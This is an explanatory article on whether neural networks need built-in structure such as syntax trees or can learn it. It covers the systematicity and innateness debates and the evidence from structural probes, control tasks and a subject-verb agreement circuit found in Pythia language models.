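# Learned versus built-in structure in neural networks

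## What the critics claimed about structure and innateness

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. It learns from examples through repeated small changes to the strengths of those connections. Since the 1980s, critics from linguistics, philosophy and psychology have objected that such programs lack the structure intelligence needs. This structure includes trees that show how words group into phrases, variables that can stand for any item, and models of objects and places. Many of the critics also argued that the structure must exist before learning begins. Researchers have since reported finding such structure in networks whose designers did not explicitly build it in.

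Suppose someone trains a network only to predict the next word of a text, and later finds inside it the syntax tree that a linguist would draw for a sentence. The critics can say that they predicted the tree, but the network's defenders can say that nobody had to build it in.

Both replies can be correct because they answer different claims. The structure claim is that intelligence needs structured representations. The innateness claim is that this structure must be present before learning, put there by biology in an animal or by design in a machine. One can accept the first claim without the second, because a learned tree still counts as a structured representation. The imagined discovery would support the structure claim if the network uses the tree. It would weaken the innateness claim only to the extent that the network had not been given the tree, or something that serves most of the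 same functions, before or during training.

### How a network learns to predict words

Each unit in a network multiplies each number it receives by the strength (the weight) of the connection it came along, adds up the results, and passes on a simple function of the sum. The numbers that units produce are the network's activations. Before training, the weights are usually random and the output is noise.

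To train a language model, the kind of network that predicts text, engineers feed it a stretch of text, and it returns a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. A formula called the objective scores the result. The usual score is a loss $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigned to the word that really did come next, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how $L$ would respond to a small change in each weight $w$. The learning rule, gradient descent, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

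$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The computer repeats this over millions or billions of words. The objective has no terms for nouns, verbs or phrases.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each word of the input and revises these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step at which information moves between words. For position $i$ the network computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every position $j$ that $i$ may draw on it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It compares the query with each key, turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted sum of the values:

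$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. After "the keys to the cabinet", a well-trained model can use this step to fetch the plural from "keys" and pass over the nearer noun, and so favour "are" over "is". The designer decides that each position can draw on all the earlier ones. Training decides what it draws. So a transformer's design contains no tree, but it does contain a general device for linking distant words, and a general device is already something.

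### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known version of the structure claim in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They attacked connectionism, which was then the name for research that modelled the mind with neural networks. They contrasted it with what they called the classical view, which holds that mental representations have parts combined by a syntax, and that mental processes respond to how those parts are combined.

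An older argument for the classical view starts from productivity. Speakers can in principle understand endlessly many sentences with finite means, so they must build those sentences from reusable parts. Some connectionists did not accept the premise. David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland pointed to how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this a poor reply, since people easily understand "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", but they set productivity aside and argued from a weaker premise.

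Their weaker premise is systematicity. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Someone who learns a language by memorising an enormous phrase book can learn any entry without the others, and might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. Constituents would explain why. "Dogs" and "cats" are both noun phrases, and English allows the pattern noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, so a person who has that pattern can understand all four combinations. If each sentence were an unanalysed whole, there would be no explanation for why understanding one goes with understanding the others.

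Fodor and Pylyshyn then made the same argument about thought. They claimed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must consist of the same parts, arranged differently. They expected this to hold for animals too, so a creature that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle should be able to learn the reverse. They also extended the argument to inference, claiming that a mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" should also infer P from "P and Q". Nothing requires this in a network that gives each whole proposition its own node. They wrote that, as far as the architecture goes, "any collection of (causally connected) representational states is a possible mind", including one that draws the inference only from an arbitrary subset of premises.

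The critics anticipated the obvious reply that one could simply build networks that have both nodes or neither. They answered that stipulating this pattern does not explain it. Connectionists, they said, needed a mechanism that makes systematic minds the normal outcome, and the only known one was classical architecture.

One systematic network would not refute this argument, which concerns what an architecture guarantees. But training might be the missing mechanism. If the data and the objective push almost any starting network towards reusable parts, then training explains systematicity where the architecture alone does not. Whether they push that hard is an empirical question that nobody could have settled in 1988. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also disputed the critics' description of connectionists. They argued that connectionists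 were already trying to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main disagreement. That reply leads to a dilemma, set out in the abstract of *Systematicity redux*, a later article on the dispute: a network either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a symbol system, and so offers no rival theory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn say in a footnote that "Classical architecture is therefore neutral on the Empiricism/Nativism issue", and that connectionism is too. They did not argue from systematicity to innateness. Fodor himself was one of philosophy's most committed nativists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he argued that all lexical concepts (roughly, the concepts that single words express) are innate, but that argument is independent of the one from systematicity.

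### Chomsky and Marcus on what comes first

Noam Chomsky appears in nearly every version of the dispute, but the claims at issue are about human children, not how to build machines. Ramsey and Stich (1990), in *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, asked how much successful networks would threaten Chomsky's argument, which they reconstructed in two steps. In the first, which concerns structure, Chomsky argues that adult speakers have a grammar stored in the mind, because no other account explains how they can judge whether any of endlessly many new sentences is well formed or ambiguous. Innateness enters at the second step, where he asks how a child could arrive at that grammar from the speech it hears, which he considers too limited to single out the right one (the "poverty of the stimulus").

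Ramsey and Stich found three conclusions of increasing strength in the second step. The weakest, which they call minimal nativism, is that the child starts with a learning mechanism strongly biased towards some grammars and against others. Machine learning researchers would call this an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Ramsey and Stich thought that minimal nativism could survive any connectionist result, since a network that acquired English from a child's evidence would itself need a suitable bias. The middle conclusion is that the bias goes beyond anything an empiricist can allow. Chomsky supports it with a thought experiment about a competent scientist who has the child's data, every ordinary method of inference and a preference for simple theories, but still cannot tell which of the many grammars that fit the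 data is correct. The strongest conclusion, which Ramsey and Stich call rationalism, is the only one they could imagine a network's achievements showing to be false. A network that learns syntax is therefore much weaker evidence against Chomsky than it first appears, unless one specifies which of his conclusions it is supposed to refute.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made claims about machines, and he has defended the critics' case on both structure and innateness, though with less confidence on innateness. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he showed that small three-layer networks failed to acquire various aspects of symbol manipulation, by which he means operations over variables and structured expressions, as in algebra or a programming language. He also cited his laboratory's experiments, in which infants applied abstract patterns to new examples. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't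 Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), he quotes the book's cautious conclusion that the experiments "surely do not guarantee that the capacities of symbol manipulation are innate".

The 2022 essay also distinguishes the two claims especially clearly. Marcus treats how a system arises as a question about development, and how it operates once developed as a question about computation. He sorts systems into three groups: those with symbol manipulation built in, those that lack it but have an innate learning apparatus strong enough to acquire it, and those that never acquire it. He placed the neural networks of 2022 in the third group, with some caveats. That placement is a prediction about structure, so evidence from inside networks can count against it. A network that moved to the second group would refute the placement but not his fallback claim that *something* must be innate for the acquisition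 to succeed.

His more specific list of that something came earlier. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things,

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate formats of representation, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would set $r$ and $k$ to zero and leave $a$ as little more than a rule for adjusting weights. Marcus thinks that this is impossible in the strict sense, and cites mathematical results to the effect that every learner must have some algorithm and some format that favour certain generalisations. For artificial intelligence he proposed ten candidates for building in:

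- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- a distinction between types and tokens (between "dog" and this particular dog)
- the means to represent sets, places, routes and movements along them, obstacles, and individuals that persist over time
- a way of representing what objects afford, that is, what one can do with them
- spatiotemporal contiguity
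- causality
- translational invariance (a cat is a cat wherever it sits in the picture)
- a capacity for weighing costs and benefits

The list combines primitives from *The Algebraic Mind* with others from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who studies what infants know about objects, places and agents. Marcus called it preliminary and soon regretted leaving out time. He also admitted that his positive case was the weaker part of the paper, because nobody had searched systematically for built-in knowledge that helps with many kinds of problems.

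The critics did not deny learning. Marcus (2022), in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, says he knows of no nativist who ever did, and describes Chomsky's "language acquisition device" as a learning mechanism that sets parameters from data. He then argues that since learning mechanisms have to come from somewhere, at least one must be innate, so everyone who believes in learning is already a nativist. This is true but doesn't help him much, because nobody rejects it, so it can't be what the dispute is about. Even the philosopher W. V. Quine, an empiricist, readily granted it, as Ramsey and Stich note. The linguist Norbert Hornstein, replying to Marcus in *What's innate?* (2018) on the blog Faculty of Language, rightly argued that the issue was always what kind of innate machinery a learner has, not how much. He thought that asking "how much" also gives empiricists an advantage, because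 less machinery always looks simpler.

### The case for building in little

Connectionists have also held a range of views. *Rethinking Innateness* (Elman et al., 1996), the main connectionist book on child development, concluded that higher-level knowledge is probably not innate, defining "knowledge" as a specific pattern of synaptic connections in the brain. Marcus places Jeff Elman close to the blank-slate view, but the book says that connectionism should definitely not count as radical empiricism. Because it discusses constraints at several levels, it seems to disagree with Marcus more about the kind of innate structure than about the amount.

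Yann LeCun comes nearer to the position that Marcus wanted to attack. LeCun developed the convolutional network, the design behind much of computer vision. On 5 October 2017 he and Marcus met at New York University for a debate that the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced as *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*. The announcement set general mechanisms for learning from the environment against "innate domain-specific machinery". Marcus presented his ten candidates. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on them, LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate. This is Marcus's account of an opponent, but what LeCun said elsewhere fits it. (Translational invariance, the ninth item, is what a convolutional network has built in, as Marcus enjoyed pointing out.)

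By 2022 LeCun had come to accept much of the structure claim, though he still thought the structure could be learned. Marcus quotes him and his co-author Jacob Browning as writing that "everyone working in DL [deep learning] agrees that symbolic manipulation is a necessary feature" of human-like AI. Marcus called this a walk-back.

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), describes the same sequence in the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build in what they know about the domain, and it helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a method that relies on search or learning overtakes theirs once computers become cheap enough. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 won by massive search. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed systems that encoded phonemes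 and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that designers should stop building in space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, a list that overlaps a good deal with Marcus's. He would build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

Sutton doesn't deny that a capable system ends up with representations of space and objects, since it has to capture the world's complexity somehow. He disputes the engineering version of the innateness claim, that designers should build such structure in. His evidence concerns which methods win as computation grows, so it is less relevant to learners with little data, such as children. He also concedes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, so some of their structure is still built in.

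In February 2018 LeCun discussed built-in structure at Stanford with Christopher Manning, a computational linguist who favours building linguistic structure into networks. See (2018), who moderated, reports that they agreed structure is necessary but disagreed about whether it is desirable. Manning called it a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data and at a higher level of abstraction. LeCun called it a "necessary evil" and argued that any assumption a designer makes will be wrong for some of the data. He thought convolution helped optimisation, but claimed that a similar network without the constraint would work just as well after longer training. He said that the human brain has no built-in convolution and still learns to detect edges.

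Neither Manning nor LeCun had clear evidence for his position. Manning argued that because language is recursive, the networks that process it should be too, but he admitted that tree-shaped networks had produced mixed results. He himself brought up a paper in which an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network, with surprisingly little built-in structure, did well at parsing. LeCun's claim about longer training was a prediction about a network that he did not show that day.

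At one point the critics could not agree on whether the hierarchy in a convolutional network is built in or learned. Their disagreement is understandable, since design and training both contribute. A designer stacks the layers and makes each filter apply the same weights across the whole image. Training then leads early layers to respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes, a result the designer doesn't specify but the architecture makes likely. Whether the hierarchy is innate therefore has no single answer, and the question becomes easier only when asked about a specific part and where it came from.

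### Six places where structure can be built in

One can usually look up where structure is built into a machine, which is hard to determine for a child. Structure is built in if the designer fixes it before training, and there are six places to check for it.

1. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and connections. A convolutional network reuses the same weights at every position of an image.
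2. The initial weights. Designers normally draw them at random, but they could choose them. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote a suggestion by Rumelhart and McClelland that innate knowledge might be "simply the prewired connections", and a network with chosen starting weights would be the machine version.
3. The learning rule. Many settings of the weights fit the same data, and gradient descent reaches some of them more readily than others. An audience question at Stanford concerned this idea, known as implicit regularisation.
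4. The objective. LeCun's 2022 plan for an autonomous agent, as Marcus describes it, has a hard-wired module that computes the agent's "discomfort" and that no training can alter.
5. The training data. A Go position keeps its value when one rotates or reflects the board, and DeepMind's engineers used a special sampling procedure to present their Go network with those variants.
6. An attached program. The same Go system joins its network to a hand-written tree search that tries out moves and countermoves.

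Structure is easy to notice in a tree search but easy to overlook when it is a preference that comes from gradient descent. Training data can also carry a great deal of structure into a network whose architecture seems to have none. For example, finding a tree inside a plain transformer is not very surprising if it was trained on sentences whose phrases were already bracketed.

### Finding structure and testing whether the network uses it

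All of this assumes that one can tell what a network contains. Its activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers. The standard tool for interpreting them is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. To look for grammatical number, for example, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through a trained language model, records the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier to tell from them whether the subject is singular or plural. The language model's weights stay fixed. If the classifier succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain the information in a form it can extract.

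A probe's success in reading a property from a network's activations is weaker evidence than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a probe with enough capacity may compute the property from the raw identity of the words, even if the network had not worked it out. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing its results with those of the same probe on an untrained network or on scrambled labels. Second, even with a perfect probe, the information it finds can be present in the activations without affecting the network's output.

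A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe has found. The researcher changes the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. For example, if the probe has found a direction that separates singular from plural subjects, the researcher can shift the activations for a singular sentence along that direction towards the plural, run the remaining layers, and see whether the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is". To be convincing, the intervention should change the number of the verb and leave the rest of the prediction roughly as it was.

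Interventions can also mislead. A large intervention can produce activations that never occur in normal operation, so a change in the output may show only that the network was disrupted. A failed intervention is ambiguous too, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere, or the probe may have found a direction that only correlates with the one the network uses.

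## Syntax trees recovered from word vectors

In 2018 Christopher Manning argued that designers should build linguistic structure into networks. A year later he published evidence that networks can learn much of it without that help. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) examined two language models, ELMo and BERT. ELMo is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word while updating a running summary, and it does this in both directions. BERT is a transformer trained to predict words masked out of a text. Neither model's training included syntax trees, but Hewitt and Manning reported that a simple transformation of the models' word vectors yields roughly the trees linguists would draw.

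Training a model to predict words can reward it for learning the tree structure of sentences. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a Stanford NLP article that accompanied the paper, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". A model that treated "the store was out of food" as a clause would predict that the chef leaves for another store, but he is much more likely to stock up and return to his restaurant. Connecting "was" with "chef" therefore improves the model's predictions.

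### A tree as a table of distances

Hewitt and Manning worked with dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "the keys to the cabinet rattle", "keys" depends on the verb "rattle", "to" depends on "keys", "cabinet" depends on "to", and each "the" depends on its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

| | the (1) | keys | to | the (2) | cabinet | rattle |
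|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the (1)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **keys** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **to** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **the (2)** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **cabinet** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **rattle** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The verb "rattle" agrees with "keys", which is one link away in the tree. "Cabinet" is right next to "rattle" in the sentence but three links away in the tree.

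The table holds the same information as the tree, except for the direction of the links. One can redraw the tree from the table by joining every pair of words at distance 1, or fill in the table by counting links in the tree. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) gives a short proof of this. To find out whether a network's vectors contain a tree, one therefore need only check whether the distances between the vectors match the table.

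### How the structural probe works

At any given layer, the network holds one vector $h_i$ for each word $i$. Raw distances between these vectors would make a poor test, because a vector also carries the word's meaning and much else. The probe therefore learns a matrix $B$ that keeps the directions relevant to syntax and shrinks the others. It predicts the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$ as the squared distance between their transformed vectors:

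$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Hewitt and Manning fitted $B$ to the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences that people have annotated with their grammatical structure. If $d_T(i,j)$ is the true tree distance and $|s|$ the number of words in sentence $s$, gradient descent looks for the $B$ that minimises

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \, d_T(i,j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \, \right|$$

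A single $B$ has to serve every sentence.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, but there is also a geometrical reason. If the verb "rattle" is at the origin and every link in the tree is one unit long and has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, then the path from "rattle" to "cabinet" takes three perpendicular steps. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is 3, as in the table. Ordinary distances can't match the tree in this way, because "keys" has three neighbours ("the", "to" and "rattle"), each at distance 1 from it and at distance 2 from one another. "Keys" would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible for three separate points.

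Hewitt and Manning used the same construction to find the direction of the links. They trained a second probe in which the squared length of a word's vector predicts its depth, the number of links between the word and the top of the tree. The shallowest word is the root, usually the main verb. When two words are linked, the deeper one depends on the other.

The predicted distances are never whole numbers, so the researchers can't simply join the words at distance 1. Instead, they compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) names Prim's algorithm as a way to do this, which starts from any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between a connected word and an unconnected one.

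The score is the share of the annotators' links that appear in the recovered tree. Suppose the probe puts "rattle" at a distance of 0.9 from "cabinet" and 1.4 from "keys", and gets everything else right. The spanning tree then links the verb to the wrong noun and still scores four out of five, although the missing link is the one that determines whether the verb should be singular or plural.

### The original scores

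Hewitt and Manning compared the networks with several baselines. The simplest ignores the vectors and links each word to the next one, which would find three of the five links in the sentence about the keys. Others apply the probe to ELMo's vectors for words in isolation, or to averages of those vectors weighted toward nearby words. The most informative baseline passes the isolated-word vectors through a recurrent layer of the same size as ELMo's but with random weights. The table gives percentages on the treebank's test sentences.

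| What the probe read | Correct links | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chain of neighbouring words) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's vectors for isolated words | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of neighbours | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The random layer differs from ELMo's first layer only in being untrained, so the 17-point gap between them measures what ELMo learned. Every baseline except the chain of neighbouring words derives from ELMo, so the table doesn't show how far BERT is ahead of an untrained transformer. The syntactic information also took up few dimensions. BERT-large has 1,024 per word, but the scores stopped improving once $B$ kept 64 or 128. Researchers still use the method. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal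 Dependencies* (2026), for example, fits a 64-dimensional $B$ at every layer of its models.

A score of 82.5% means about three wrong links in a sentence of twenty words, so Hewitt and Manning were somewhat generous in writing of evidence that "entire syntax trees" are embedded in the vectors. The accompanying Stanford NLP article shows recovered trees for sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. Some of these trees attach "the" to a verb, an error that a competent parser would not make. But the subject and verb stay close however many nouns separate them, and mostly do so even when the verb has the wrong form.

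In *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, Manning, Clark and colleagues (2020) concluded more cautiously that such models learn "major aspects" of linguistic structure without explicit supervision, and that the probe allows an "approximate reconstruction" of the trees linguists assume. They also presented evidence that some components focus on grammatical relations and on which expressions refer to the same thing. They contrasted this with the expectation that a word predictor would be a giant store of associations, recording how often "kitchen" follows "restaurant". In Stanford HAI's *How AI Systems Use Mad Libs to Teach Themselves Grammar*, Manning said that the models "self-organize to discover and learn the structure of human language".

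Even a perfect table of distances would not distinguish a subject from an object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that squared distances cannot represent the presence, type and direction of a relation all at once. This matters for the argument from systematicity, since "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" have trees of the same shape and differ in which noun is the subject. According to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), the Polar Probe, a newer version of the structural probe, predicts the label and direction of each link while keeping the distances.

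### Did the probe learn to parse?

Because the probe trains on annotated trees, it may have learned the grammar from the identity of the words rather than recovered it from the vectors. The baselines are evidence against this, because the same probe did badly on ELMo's vectors for isolated words.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed a more general check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives each word a fixed answer chosen at random. If the real task is to name parts of speech, the control task might assign tag 17 to every "cabinet" and tag 4 to every "rattle". No language model can have learned these tags from text, so a probe that reproduces them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. Linear probes were more selective than probes with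 extra layers, which could memorise much of the random assignment. The deeper probes' good scores on the real task were therefore weaker evidence of what the language model had learned.

The structural probe is linear, which makes it safer than a nonlinear one. But Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech and single dependency links, so their results support the structural probe only by analogy.

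The random recurrent layer is more direct evidence, because the same probe, trained on the same trees, scored 17 points lower on that layer's vectors.

### Does word meaning do the work?

A probe can also find the correct links between words without detecting syntax. Anyone who knows what "chef", "cooked" and "soup" mean can guess how they connect in an ordinary sentence without using grammar. Similarly, if the vectors encode which words tend to go together, the probe may predict the links from those associations.

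Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell (2021) tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* They took probes trained on normal text and applied them to grammatical sentences containing invented words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Every combination of probe and language model did worse on these sentences. One of the two probes scored 15.4 points lower on average, and with BERT, one probe's lead over the baseline shrank by 53%.

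Part of the original score therefore came from meaning. But the probes still beat the baselines in most cases, so meaning doesn't explain all of it. The drop may also exaggerate the role of meaning, because invented words are absent from a language model's training data and may make it represent the whole sentence less well. The evidence suggests that the vectors contain syntactic information but that the 2019 scores overstate how much.

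### Thirty-two models and a missing correlation

Neither of these checks shows that a network uses its tree. If networks do use their trees, one might expect models with more accurate trees to be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 openly available models with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

They trained three probes on each model. The first was the structural probe. The second was a variant that may only rotate the space and stretch it along its axes, and the third predicts which word each word depends on. For grammar they used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test suites with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, and the model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. The researchers then fitted a straight line across the models,

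$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \epsilon$$

where $y$ is the accuracy on BLiMP, $x$ is the probe's score on the acceptable sentences and $\epsilon$ is the error. A slope $\beta_1$ of 1 would mean that a model with a probe score ten points higher also tends to have ten points more on grammar. These are the results for the structural probe:

| Grammar tested | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
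|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | −0.028 | 1.0 | −0.033 |
| Anaphor agreement | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |

Over the whole benchmark, the probe score accounts for roughly 5% of the differences between models, as measured by adjusted $R^2$. The second probe did no better (slope 0.127, adjusted $R^2$ 0.035), and the third had a slope of zero. The relation is also absent where one would most expect it, in subject-verb agreement and in filler-gap dependencies, such as the one between "what" and the missing object in "what did the chef buy".

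Anaphor agreement, as in the choice between "himself" and "herself", is the exception. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because of a fourth probe, which they built as a control. It estimates similarities between words as an older, context-free word model would measure them. This has nothing to do with syntax, yet the probe predicted how well the models handled irregular word forms. If an irrelevant probe can correlate with one grammatical test by accident, a single correlation for a relevant probe is weak evidence.

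The regression also has a weakness, because it needs the models' scores to vary. If all 32 models had usable trees and good grammar, their scores would lie close together, and a line fitted to them would show little even if every model relied on its tree. In discussing the third probe, Agarwal and colleagues note how little the grammar scores vary.

Their comparison within each model is harder to explain away. They took four of BLiMP's most difficult suites, two on subject-verb agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies, and identified the critical edge for each pair, the one link that should determine which sentence is acceptable. Then they checked whether the probe found that link in the same cases where the model chose the right sentence. In three of the four suites, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as two fair coin tosses would. The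 trees of whole sentences were hardly more informative. Only 8 of the 67 suites had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right than for those they got wrong.

This weakens the inference that a model with a good probe score works with trees. The models may still use syntax, because they may encode the relevant relation in another layer or in a form that a linear probe misses. Agarwal and colleagues carried out no causal interventions, but they report two earlier attempts. Tucker and colleagues (2021) altered word vectors based on what a probe had identified. This sometimes changed the model's behaviour as predicted, but not consistently across models and probes. Eisape and colleagues (2022) intervened on the internal states of GPT-2 while it generated text.

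### The agreement circuit

A different approach starts from a behaviour and works back to the parts of the network that produce it. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, and ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m. The developers of the Pythia models published snapshots from many points in training.

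In the test, a model should prefer "is" to "are" after phrases like "the key to the cabinet", and "are" to "is" after phrases like "the keys to the cabinet". It has to get both right to score. After 512 training steps, every model always preferred the singular verb, and none reached 2% accuracy. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%, and pythia-1b had 99.0%. Neither figure rose after that, and by the end of training they had fallen to 91.7% and 94.8%.

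Much inside the models continued to change. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, separate copies of the attention step that can each fetch different information. In pythia-1b, two heads in the last layer at first carried the subject's number to the place where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and many of the neurons (individual units) that had worked with the old heads now worked with the new one. No model had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training. Controlling agreement to a given degree also tended to take fewer neurons as training went on, except in two runs with unstable training.

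Yao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of cooperating components, that does most of the matching of verbs to subjects in the fully trained pythia-1b. They found one with 18 neurons and a single attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plurals. The head carries this information forward, and the other eight neurons, at the end of the circuit, raise or lower the probability of each verb form.

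Two interventions show how much the circuit matters. Both use the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of how many times more probable the model makes the right verb than the wrong one. Normally $G$ is 3.48, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1. When the researchers replaced the circuit's activations with their average values, so that they no longer carried any information about this particular subject, $G$ fell to 0.76, or about 2 to 1. The circuit is therefore 78% necessary:

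$$\frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 0.78$$

For the second intervention they ran the model on a sentence with a singular subject and inserted the circuit's activations from the plural version, or the other way round. A complete swap would have turned $G$ from 3.48 into −3.48. It went to −2.29, which makes the circuit 83% sufficient:

$$\frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 0.83$$

This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, and the result extends beyond the sentences used to find the circuit. In sentences with relative clauses, the circuit was 76 to 86% necessary and 80 to 89% sufficient, and in examples from Wikipedia it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. But it failed when the researchers added an adverb to the templates. They chose some of the neurons by hand, and they don't consider the circuit the complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition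 also carry information about number.

### Is so small a circuit a tree?

The circuit by itself does not establish that the network uses a full syntax tree. It carries only whether the subject is plural, from one word to the place where the verb belongs. Yao and colleagues narrowed the head's contribution to a single dimension. In the table of distances for "the keys to the cabinet rattle", this corresponds to the single cell for "keys" and "rattle".

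A tree might still be involved in how the head selects its source. The 18 neurons don't explain why it fetches the number of "keys" rather than "cabinet". That choice could depend on a representation of the whole sentence, or on a simple rule such as "take the first noun", which gives the right answer for every sentence of the form "the keys to the cabinet". The Wikipedia examples make such a crude rule less likely as the full explanation, but they don't exclude a somewhat better one. The finished pythia-1b made errors when the intervening noun differed in number from the subject. This suggests that nearby words still have some influence, which a strict rule over trees would not allow.

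The circuit may also explain why probe scores predict so little. The score counts every link equally, including the many easy ones between "the" and its noun, while agreement in pythia-1b depends largely on one narrow channel. A model could therefore have a mediocre probe score and still have an excellent channel for agreement. This is speculation, since none of these studies compared the two measures in the same model.

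The evidence so far supports a weaker claim about structure than the 2019 paper suggested. Networks represent grammatical relations between distant words, and at least one such relation affects what they predict. The critics asked for more than this. On the classical view, the same constituents take part in agreement, interpretation and inference, whereas a network with a separate circuit for each grammatical dependency could get most sentences right without any representation that ties those dependencies together. An experiment could distinguish the two possibilities by changing the vectors so that the probe's tree attaches the verb to another noun, then testing whether agreement, the choice of pronouns and the answers to questions about the sentence all change with it. If they did so reliably, it would be fair to say that the network uses a tree.

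### Language models that build trees by design

Some researchers built trees into the model, as Manning recommended in 2018. Recurrent neural network grammars, which Miguel Ballesteros helped to develop, are trained on sentences labeled with their structure, so designers supply the trees in the data and a means of using them in the architecture. MIT's *Teaching language models grammar really does make them smarter* describes tests in which these models did better on some fairly sophisticated rules than models with little or no grammar in their training, and needed a fraction of the data. Ballesteros said the plain sequential models seemed unaffected when a sentence ended in an ungrammatical phrase. These results are older and concern weaker plain models than today's, but the smaller data requirement is what Manning had predicted.

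Structure-inducing language models receive less help. They learn from plain text, as BERT does, but their architecture makes them form some hierarchy for every sentence, and training determines which one. Structformer, for example, has a component that estimates how the words group together and uses that estimate to guide attention. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) compares Structformer with two other designs, UDGN and GPST, on English and on artificial strings of brackets, where the correct nesting is known exactly. Earlier evaluations were mostly small and hard to compare with one another, which is a reason for caution about any general claim that a built-in tree helps.

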